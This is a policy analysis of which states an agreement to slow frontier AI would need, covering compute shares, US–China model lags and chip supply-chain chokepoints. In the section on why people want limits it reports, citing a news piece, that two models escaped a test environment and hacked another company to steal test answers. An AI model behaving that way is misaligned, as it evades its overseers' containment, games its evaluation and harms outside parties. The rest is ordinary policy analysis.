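# Which states an agreement to restrain frontier AI would need, and how new national AI programmes change the race

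## What an agreement would restrain and what makes a state essential to it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Unlike a program that does one job, such as recognising faces, the same frontier system can write software, draft contracts and work on open problems in mathematics. A few companies build these systems, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, followed by DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers. Since 2023 researchers, campaign groups and, more recently, employees of those companies have proposed that states agree to slow or stop the development of more capable systems. States bound by such an agreement are its parties, and all other states are outsiders. Much of the argument over these proposals is about how many outsiders, and which ones, an agreement can have before it stops working.

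### Why the frontier runs on thousands of chips

A frontier model starts as an enormous set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. An automated process called training then repeatedly feeds the model text and other data and adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. Today's models have hundreds of billions to trillions of parameters, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Each adjustment takes arithmetic, which developers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each roughly one addition or multiplication. Compute is the capacity to do this arithmetic, and specialised chips in data centres supply it.

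Analysts measure the combined computing power of different chips in "H100-equivalents", named after a chip made by the American company Nvidia. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps half that in a real training run. At that lower rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take a single H100 about 6,300 years. Data centres are so large because finishing the same run in three months would take 25,000 H100s working together. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on clusters of such chips in 2026, roughly 2% of the country's GDP.

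This need for so much hardware gives governments something they can control. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of recent proposals, repeats an earlier description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A data centre that draws as much power as a city is hard to hide, a supplier can refuse to sell chips, and an inspector who knows the number of chips and the hours they ran can work out how much training they could have done. Most proposals therefore rely on a training threshold, a limit on the total FLOP used to train one model.

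A training-compute threshold is a crude way to limit capability. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, but this is only an observed pattern and could break. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which that amount falls threefold each year. On that trend, a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP within five years to keep excluding equally capable systems.

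### Why some people want limits and others do not

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints in full. They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The underlying worry is misalignment, meaning that a system may pursue goals its developers did not intend, and this may become apparent only once the system has the means to act on them. People would have less time to notice if systems designed their own successors. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that shortly before the statement, two OpenAI models broke out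 of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test.

The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but it did not call for a slowdown now. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had made a similar request in June, for a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow or temporarily pause development together. The companies want governments involved because each of them loses by stopping alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names this problem in its title. All the companies might prefer that everyone slow down, yet each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, and states face the same problem with one another.

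Scher and colleagues go much further and target superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, and they argue that governments would not accept even a 10% chance of extinction from any other industry.

The US government has answered that losing the race is the greater danger. "Whoever wins AI wins," President Trump told reporters in September 2026, a day after Anthropic's chief executive urged the industry to slow down (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Trump and his allies treat the warnings as overblown or self-serving, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). Hajdari's *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) found no sign that Beijing wants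 to slow down either, and Chinese experts quoted in Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026) regard the American debate as a way to contain China.

The United States and China each suspect that restraint would favour the other, and both have reason to. A freeze at present levels would preserve the American lead. An agreement that let China catch up first would remove it, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of that lead among the drawbacks of their own plan. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the essayist Scott Alexander, who supports a negotiated slowdown, says he thinks China would accept one partly because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie, which is also a reason for Washington to object.

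Other objections apply whichever country leads. Delay means going without whatever the delayed systems would have delivered, including medical cures, and Alexander grants that blocking technology has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, argues that safety comes from openness because outsiders can inspect published models and build defences. Some critics fear the enforcement more than the technology. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) responds to people who had called chip tracking a "global panopticon". The tracking falls on a handful of chip companies and their large customers, so the charge seems exaggerated for now, though it would be stronger if dangerous training ever became possible on ordinary computers. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI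 risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that the two governments exchange technical practices on narrow dangers such as cyberattacks and avoid arms-control-style bargaining.

### A halt, a slower pace, or a ceiling with oversight

Supporters of an agreement disagree about what it should restrain. A halt would stop the frontier where it is. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller ones. People could keep using existing models. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, because they would undo the limit on compute, and forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would need about four years to reach the banned level, which suggests how wide a margin the drafters wanted. A halt requires the most participation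 of any kind of agreement, because every outsider has as long as the halt lasts to reach a fixed frontier.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, wants frontier AI development to continue under joint supervision. In its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, the United States and China audit each other's data centres and raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same rate. They pause in the mid-2030s, when their systems match the best human experts, and superintelligence arrives around 2040. Such an agreement can begin with two states because other countries would have to catch up with leaders who are still advancing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain, according to his interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the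 ending* (2026). Alexander, however, calls including other countries a "nice gesture" and not strictly necessary.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a compute threshold above which training is overseen rather than banned outright. A developer that crosses it must submit its models, security and management to audit, and an international network of public AI safety institutes could pause a project whose risks they find unacceptable. Such an agreement needs every state where someone trains above the threshold, so the number of states depends on where the threshold is set. The proposals the paper reviews range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. One H100 crosses the lower figure in about three weeks, so almost any country with a well-equipped university would have to police its own researchers. Reaching the higher figure takes 2,500 H100s about three months, so far fewer countries would have training runs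 above it.

### Five ways a state can matter

An agreement most clearly needs the states that can build frontier AI, which takes skilled researchers, money and compute under one direction. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (2026) reports that the United States and China are far ahead of all other states. Smaller states might be able to build it by pooling their resources. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) argues that a group of mid-sized economies could train competitive models within a few years on compute they already have, plan or could acquire, though keeping up as the frontier advances would probably cost them much more.

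Some states have no leading laboratory but control part of the chip supply that every laboratory needs. Few companies design advanced AI chips, and few factories can make them. Alexander's examples are Nvidia and Intel in the United States, Huawei and SMIC in China, and TSMC in Taiwan. A government with authority over one of these firms can hold back those outside the agreement by withholding supplies, or equip them if it doesn't join.

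A laboratory can use chips in another country, so the countries that could host them matter to an agreement. Gulf states already offer energy and capital to attract developers, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Researchers can also move. Scher and colleagues guess that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so a country that took in a few hundred of them after a halt would gain substantial expertise.

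An agreement also needs someone to trace chips through sales records and electricity use, inspect data centres, staff customs posts, impose sanctions and pay for this enforcement. Countries with no ambition to build frontier AI can make a large difference to it. Epoch AI found trade figures consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia, so the diligence of Malaysian customs officers directly affects how tight a chip ban can be.

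A state can also matter because nobody can make it comply. Nuclear weapons confer this immunity, and so may a powerful protector or an economy that others cannot afford to sanction. To address this problem, Kokotajlo's plan suggests building new American data centres in, say, Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could then destroy the other's new data centres without bombing a nuclear power's home territory.

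### A test for essential states

An essential state is one whose absence would let frontier development continue despite the agreement, or would leave the agreement unenforceable. Many states matter in one of the five ways without being essential. To tell them apart, one can ask: if this state stays out, how long until it, or someone working there, passes the frozen frontier, and can the parties prevent that? (Where the frontier is still moving, the line to pass is the level the parties have reached by then.)

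In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They estimated that a pause by both countries, with no enforcement against others, would probably last a couple of years. These rough figures come from the gaps between countries' published models, and a follower may well take longer to catch up when it can no longer learn from a leader's new releases.

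Which states are essential also depends on how long the agreement is meant to last. A country outside the agreement that is three years behind in AI would hardly affect a one-year pause but could undermine a ten-year one. An agreement can also cover a state that never signs it. Scher and colleagues write that a halt "must extend to all countries", but they have in mind a coalition able to recruit most states and suppress dangerous development in the rest.

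Suppose the parties to an agreement have frozen the frontier at models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. Corvania, an invented state, has 100,000 H100s, which it rents to foreign companies, and no laboratory of its own. Its chips could complete a run of that size in under a month, leaving aside the experiments that come before one. It lacks the people to do this, but a company escaping the agreement could supply them by moving there. The parties can refuse to sell Corvania more chips, but they cannot withhold the ones it already has. To restrain it, they need its signature, inspectors in its data centres, or a threat that it believes, so Corvania is essential to the agreement if it can withstand threats.

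Tellmark has an excellent laboratory but no chips. It might pass the frontier within months if it could use a foreign data centre, but the parties can deny it access as long as every large owner of chips is a party or under their control. If Tellmark smuggled in 1,000 H100s, a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would take it more than six years at today's efficiency. But if algorithmic efficiency kept improving threefold a year, a run started three years from now could reach the same result in under three months.

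Whether they would improve that fast in a laboratory with few chips is disputed. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's launch post, one reader expected researchers to find a method that works on modest hardware, while another attributed about 90% of algorithmic progress to scale. If the second reader is right, the parties can leave Tellmark out of the agreement for many years, but only while Corvania is in it. If both are out, Tellmark's researchers can rent Corvania's chips and the wait drops to months. Deciding which states are essential therefore means considering outsiders in combination as well as one at a time.

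## What the United States and China hold

About 72% of the AI compute acquired worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to an October 2026 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that compiles public data on the AI industry. The Chinese figure includes the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI worked mainly from customs records, which are informative because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, a late stage of manufacture, and most then cross a border to reach their buyers.

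The American share of the world's AI computing power seems to be growing. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports that it reached 78% for compute acquired in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's chips by number, but its share of computing power is much lower because many of those chips are weaker, partly because American export controls keep the strongest ones from China. All other countries together have a bit under a fifth of the world's computing power.

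### Location, ownership and use

The gap looks wider when compute is counted by owner. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, less than any of the top American owners, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which the industry calls hyperscalers, together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's figures. Google alone owned about a quarter.

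Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of these were running, since installing chips in a data centre can take months. Just over 5% of the total is about a million H100-equivalents, compared with Google's five million.

The 5% figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute there. Including them raises China's share to about 8%, and the remaining gap to 10% probably comes from differences in method and date.

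Totals go out of date faster than shares do. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, about as much as China's total stock at the end of 2025.

Counting chips by user gives different shares again, because many of the leading developers rent their compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10% to 15% of the compute running worldwide. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta probably used less than half. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, smaller developers'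 models and AI for fields such as biology and robotics. A government that ordered a crash programme could therefore find a lot of extra compute at companies that do no frontier work.

If an American cloud company builds a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer, the chips count as Malaysian by location, American by owner and Chinese by user. An agreement has to deal with each country separately, because inspectors need the Malaysian government's permission to enter, Washington can order the owner to cut off its customer, and the Chinese developer gets the finished model.

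Chinese companies can generally rent compute from American cloud providers legally under US export controls, subject to some checks on the customer and the purpose, as Epoch AI notes. Nobody outside the industry knows how much they rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* observes that if cloud providers track the figure, they don't publish it. The main American providers hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold. If Chinese customers rented just 5% of the providers' holdings, they would have nearly as much rented compute as Chinese companies own. This is the largest gap in the compute figures, and China may be stronger than those figures suggest. Renting also gives Washington some leverage, because the American owners can end a rental.

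### One campus in Inner Mongolia

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, worked out its size from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, because a building's cooling capacity limits how much power its chips can draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for dense AI servers. Some images showed coloured ghosting around the cooling fans, a sign that they were turning, and the researchers concluded that three of the four buildings were in use.

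Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the Horinger campus held about 105,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 910Bs. Going by Huawei's disclosures, a 910C has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100. That makes the campus equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. In a broad search of Chinese sites, Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

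The ratio has already changed, because by late November Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* listed the Tennessee site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would put Horinger at about 5.5% of that capacity. The fourth building should bring Horinger to about 104,000 by the end of December, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 for early 2028. For comparison, OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2023.

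Horinger is still large enough to matter to an agreement. At half the rated speed of its chips, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month, while Colossus 2 would need less than two days. It would pass 10²⁴ FLOP, above which Scher and colleagues would ban training, in about seven hours. Huawei's chips may perform worse in practice than on paper, so Horinger would probably take a little longer. The eighteenfold difference between the two countries' showpiece sites affects how many experiments each can run and how many people each can serve, but China could still train frontier models.

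### How far apart the best models are

Recorded training of large models is even more concentrated than the distribution of chips. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models, according to Poleg's chart *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, which draws on Epoch AI's database of notable models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses the same database, cautions that its entries are selected by hand and are not a complete count. The database could easily miss a small or secret model, but it is unlikely to miss a third country's frontier model that is in public use.

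The United States leads China by much less in models than in chips. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang estimated in November 2026 that American models were six to nine months ahead and that the United States had about seven times as much compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute and a lead of a few months in research. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Wang adds that American salaries and compute draw many Chinese researchers to the United States.

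The newest measurement of China's lag behind the United States covers only computer security. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, while closed models stay on their developers' servers. The measurement therefore compares open models with closed ones, and only roughly compares the two countries. If a Chinese company has a stronger closed model, the national lag is shorter.

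Stanford's index puts the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. People who think the race is already even can cite this figure, but it is compatible with a lag of half a year or more. The lag is the gap in scores divided by the speed at which scores rise. If the leading score rises by 5% a year, a 2.7% gap is a lag of about six and a half months, and at 10% a year it is a little over three months.

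Percentages can also mislead because they depend on where a scale starts. Suppose that evaluators rate models from head-to-head contests, as chess federations rate players, and that the best model has 1,500 points. A rival rated 2.7% lower is 40 points behind and would win about 44 of every 100 contests. Adding 1,000 points to both ratings would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing how often the rival wins. A lag measured in months avoids this problem and is more useful for an agreement, because the parties need to know how long they have.

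These difficulties became visible in mid-July 2026, when Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3. Independent evaluators placed the model third on a leading capability index, behind two American systems. Cain (2026), in *China has subverted the AI race*, took this as a sign that the American lead is fragile. Three months later, Wang still called the lead undisputed. Both may be right, because a ranking doesn't show how far a model is behind those above it. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5, briefly the most capable system in the world, on 9 June, about five weeks before K3. The lag would be five weeks only if K3 had matched Fable 5. Otherwise the lag runs from the date when an American model first reached K3's score, and third place is consistent with a lag of a few weeks or many months.

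The release of K3 also started an argument about where Chinese developers get their compute. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reports that an American agency then began to map how Chinese companies legally rent access to overseas Nvidia chips that they cannot buy. The more Chinese models depend on these rentals, the less their quality shows what China could do if Washington blocked that access.

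### What unreleased models hide

Every comparison so far uses publicly released models, and developers choose when to release them. OpenAI cancelled a release in September 2026 over safety concerns, as Parrack mentions, and a cancelled model never appears in a public ranking. Governments also affect release dates. An American export-control order suspended access to Fable 5 for about three weeks in June. According to Cain, the White House has also drawn up a voluntary framework that would give officials 30 days to examine new models before release.

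The size of the error depends on how long each side holds a finished model before releasing it. Suppose an American laboratory waits three months, a Chinese one waits one month, and the Chinese model is released seven months after an American model of equal ability. The Chinese laboratory then finished nine months behind, which is the seven-month public lag plus the three-month American delay, minus the one-month Chinese delay. A 30-day review in Washington would shorten the public lag by about a month without any Chinese progress.

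Unreleased models could make the real American lead longer or shorter than the public one. The usual assumption is that it is longer, because American laboratories hold back more. That is a reasonable guess, since the makers of the best-known Chinese models give them away, but a Chinese company or ministry could hide a strong model without it appearing in any index. Anyone drafting a pause also has to decide whether the frozen frontier is the best model on sale or the best one in a laboratory.

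### How much time a partial pause would buy

Compute and models are concentrated in the United States and China. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement would need both states, but that the two together would not be enough. If only China stopped, the frontier would advance much as before. They estimate that an American pause alone would hold for about six months, and a joint pause without enforcement elsewhere for perhaps a couple of years.

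Both estimates treat the gap between published models as the time a follower would need to close it, which is correct only if the follower advances as fast as the leader did. A six-month lag means the leader was at the follower's present level six months ago. If the frontier were frozen, a follower moving at half the leader's speed would take a year to reach it, and one that had found a better method might take three months.

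Scher and colleagues' six-month figure for the lag has held up fairly well after a year. It is now at the low end of Wang's range of six to nine months, and it agrees with Epoch AI's result for computer security. K3 is no clear reason to shorten it.

Estimating the catch-up time from compute gives a longer figure. Parrack puts a leading American laboratory's compute at about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, it falls by a factor of 3.5 in about 14 months. By then a Chinese laboratory with no new chips could reproduce the American model using the same share of its machines as the American laboratory had used. The same calculation gives two years for the national compute gap of nine to one. These times would be shorter if Chinese laboratories put a larger share of their existing chips into a single run or obtained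 new ones, although Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia this year.

That last possibility is serious. The compute in China at the end of 2025 totalled about 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI had at the time. It belonged to many companies, which were using it for other work, but a government that saw an American pause as its opportunity could pool much of it. Parrack lists such pooling among the objections to his own argument.

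Chinese models trail American ones by months, while Chinese compute trails by years, probably because Chinese developers have benefited from rented foreign chips, ideas published elsewhere and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In a pause, Washington could order American cloud companies to stop renting chips to them. Published ideas and models already on sale would still help Chinese developers catch up to the frozen frontier, but not move beyond it. Parrack warns that China could erase much or all of the American lead overnight if it copied American laboratories' algorithmic secrets or stole a model's parameters. The six-month lead could therefore easily grow to a year or more if the United States cut off access and secured its laboratories, or shrink to a few weeks if it did neither.

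A country can sustain a slowdown alone more easily than a halt. Parrack assumes that the safety case for slowing down is sound and asks whether the United States could do so without losing its lead. He estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, because running more research in parallel brings a less than proportional speed-up. American laboratories could therefore spend, for example, twice as much compute on research as their Chinese rivals, still extend their lead, and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. The argument depends on the compute advantage lasting and on the laboratories keeping their secrets. This approach also wouldn't satisfy people who want a halt, since the frontier would keep advancing at a speed partly set by China.

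The estimate of a couple of years for a joint pause is harder to test, because other countries have produced too few large models to give a good measure of how far behind they are. A lack of hardware would not guarantee a two-year lag. Just under a fifth of the world's compute is outside the United States and China. At the end of 2025 that was roughly 3.6 million H100-equivalents, about twice what OpenAI had. American companies own a good part of it. The main American cloud providers hold about 80% of the world's compute, but only 72% is in the United States, so perhaps two-fifths of the compute outside both countries belongs to companies under US jurisdiction. The other 2 million or so H100-equivalents are spread over many countries and owners. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 25,000 H100s three months, which is a little over 1% of those 2 million. If algorithms improved threefold a year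 for two more years, fewer than 3,000 H100s could achieve the same result in the same time.

The rest of the world mostly lacks people who have built a frontier model before and an organisation that lets them do it again. Its lag could well last two years or longer, but only if the experienced people stay where they are. Scher and colleagues allow a couple of years for a pause with no enforcement abroad, but even that depends on some enforcement at home, because the United States and China would have to keep their own companies and researchers from leaving.

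## States that can slow others through chips, equipment and market access

A pause by the United States and China would last longer if nobody else could buy the chips to overtake them. No country makes advanced AI chips entirely by itself, so several governments could interrupt the supply. *Pax Silica*, a paper from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, counts more than 50 points in the semiconductor supply chain where a single region controls over 65% of the world market.

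### The route of an AI chip

An American company usually designs the chip. A Taiwanese factory prints the design onto silicon wafers with Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, then cuts the wafers into small pieces called dies. Another Taiwanese plant joins the logic dies, which do the arithmetic, to stacks of Korean high-bandwidth memory, which feed them data. The finished package goes onto a circuit board, quite possibly made in China, and then into a server.

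The market shares below come from an unsigned industry analysis, closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), and are best treated as approximate.

| Step | State and main firms | Share of world market |
|---|---|---|
| Design | United States: Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | About 61% of design revenue, all chips included |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands: ASML | 100% of extreme-ultraviolet, over 60% of the older deep-ultraviolet type |
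| Photoresist, a light-sensitive coating | Japan | Over 90% |
| Fabrication | Taiwan: TSMC | About 92% of leading-edge chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea: SK Hynix, Samsung | About 88% |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan: TSMC, ASE | About 75% |

The American firm Micron makes most of the remaining high-bandwidth memory.

A refusal to sell finished chips would take effect slowly. The buyer's data centres would keep running but stop growing, and their chips would become obsolete within a few years. Chinese buyers could turn to Huawei, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's best chip of 2026 performs about half as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Software is another obstacle. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to using Nvidia's.

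Lithography machines matter over a longer period. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines print the finest patterns on a chip, using mirrors from the German company Zeiss, so Germany could in principle interrupt their supply too. A factory that already has the machines can keep using them as long as it gets parts and service, so refusing to sell new ones would mostly affect what a country can make several years later. Epoch AI expects China to have its own advanced machines only after 2030. The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, a website linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is stricter about equipment than about chips because a country could join the treaty, build a chip industry with imported machines and then withdraw.

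Chip factories use up photoresist and cannot store it for long, so a Japanese refusal to supply it would probably affect production within months. Each factory would then have to test and approve a substitute from one of the few suppliers outside Japan, which could easily take a year or more.

TSMC would be the hardest supplier to replace. Most AI chips are made with versions of one TSMC process, and according to *If Anyone Builds It*, probably only two or three plants can run it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the four leading American designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025. In a shortage they could outbid makers of phones and PCs, but money would not help a designer that TSMC refused to supply. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* concluded that a severe disruption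 would hit the US economy immediately and that there were generally no good ways to respond. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, fits about half as many transistors per unit area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to persist through 2030.

In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that month, and Chinese firms built up a stockpile of more than 10 million, enough for one to two million Huawei chips. Epoch AI expected the stockpile to run out during 2026, so the restriction took between one and two years to have its full effect. Without a stockpile it would have taken less than half a year, since Epoch AI puts the time from starting a memory wafer to finishing the chip that uses it at about five months. China's main memory maker, CXMT,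 is expanding quickly, but Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will still have about 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei gets from Chinese makers.

Of Taiwan's two steps, packaging may be the easier to rebuild elsewhere. It was the main bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, and TSMC eased the shortage within about a year by expanding, though a newcomer would need longer. If Taiwan refused to package chips, buyers would feel the effect within weeks, because packaging comes near the end of the process.

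China also supplies parts of this chain. It makes roughly half of the world's printed circuit boards, according to *Chained to China* (2025), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress. It also refines almost 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in high-performance magnets. Beijing restricted exports of rare earths and magnets in April and October 2025 and pressed Washington into compromises on tariffs (Byrappa, Buzna and Kovats, 2026). The Elcano Royal Institute expects other countries to remain partly dependent on Chinese refining for at least a decade. The United States could therefore expect retaliation if it used chips to force China into an agreement.

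### Whether the supplier states have a veto of their own

Dutch and Korean companies have already stopped some sales to China, mostly because the US wanted them to. The US Foreign Direct Product Rule covers goods made abroad with even a minimal amount of US technology. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, ASML had to halt exports of advanced lithography equipment to China, and Korean firms restricted memory sales and upgrades to their Chinese plants after direct American pressure.

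The rule lets Washington block a sale but not order one. The Dutch government can refuse ASML an export licence even if Washington wants the sale to go ahead. Either government can therefore block the supply of ASML's machines to third countries.

Refusing to supply the United States would be much harder. ASML depends on American components, TSMC would lose its largest AI customers, and Taiwan and South Korea would risk the American military support they rely on. None of these governments has tried it. If they acted together, they could probably slow American AI development more than anyone else outside the country could, and the effect on new chips would show within about half a year.

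If the United States joins an agreement, its export rules can block most chip and equipment sales by Dutch, Korean or Taiwanese firms to states outside it, even if those three governments don't sign. Their cooperation would still make enforcement easier. If the United States stayed out or withdrew, the agreement would have to rely on the three governments' own power to block exports, which they have never used against the United States.

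American policy is also an unreliable basis for a long pause. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, describes as the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export there. The Elcano Royal Institute calls the decision a concession to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, but also sees it as part of a strategy to help fund the next generation of chips by selling older ones, while keeping China 6 to 18 months behind. The Biden administration aimed for a gap of four to five years. A government that wants its companies to sell older chips to China may well resist an agreement that stops those sales.

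When one country refuses to sell, suppliers elsewhere can also profit. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) models a complete break in semiconductor trade between the United States and China. American firms would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year. South Korean firms would gain about $21 billion, EU firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion and Japanese firms $12 billion, together about four-fifths of the American loss. Chinese firms would gain only $9 billion. The model covers all semiconductors, and the most advanced AI chips have fewer alternative sellers. Still, the results show why a government that refuses to sell wants the other suppliers bound by the same rule.

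Memory makers currently lose little by refusing to sell to China. All three are effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027, so Korean firms can sell the withheld chips elsewhere. They would have more to lose under a halt, because demand from the American companies that now buy nearly all of their output would probably fall too.

### What Pax Silica commits its members to

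Washington has brought many of these suppliers into a group called Pax Silica. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories (Kertai, *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, 2026). The EU signed in June, and the European Commission presents the step as good for supply-chain security and European business (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, takes part only as an observer.

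Signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* intend to reduce "excessive dependencies", invest together and cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies" on sensitive technology. Each government therefore keeps its own export rules. The declaration does not list banned goods, require members to refuse sales or penalise those that ignore it. It also sets no limits on AI models or training. The Elcano Royal Institute calls it a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies.

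Ten members went somewhat further on 15 November 2026, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that they agreed on a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and proposed five working groups, including one on supply chains and one on security. The signatories included India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates but not the Netherlands, Germany or the EU, so the group defining sensitive technologies lacks the Dutch government, which licenses ASML's exports. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration creates no trade bans or treaty-like obligations.

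Pax Silica aims for nearly the opposite of a pause. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* quotes Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs the group, as saying in June that "governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". Members get help buying American AI products through what the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* calls a "concierge" service.

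Some of its practical arrangements could still serve an agreement later. Helberg announced a scheme called Pax Pass, which would verify cargo and speed up shipments of AI goods through Panama for trusted partners. Officials could use the same checks to identify shipments they want to stop. A common definition of sensitive technology would also save negotiators some work.

If China joined an agreement, it would be unlikely to accept Pax Silica as the enforcer. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain. The same governments could still enforce an agreement under another name.

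### How far China can do without foreign supply

In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would therefore provide less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of the confidence intervals.

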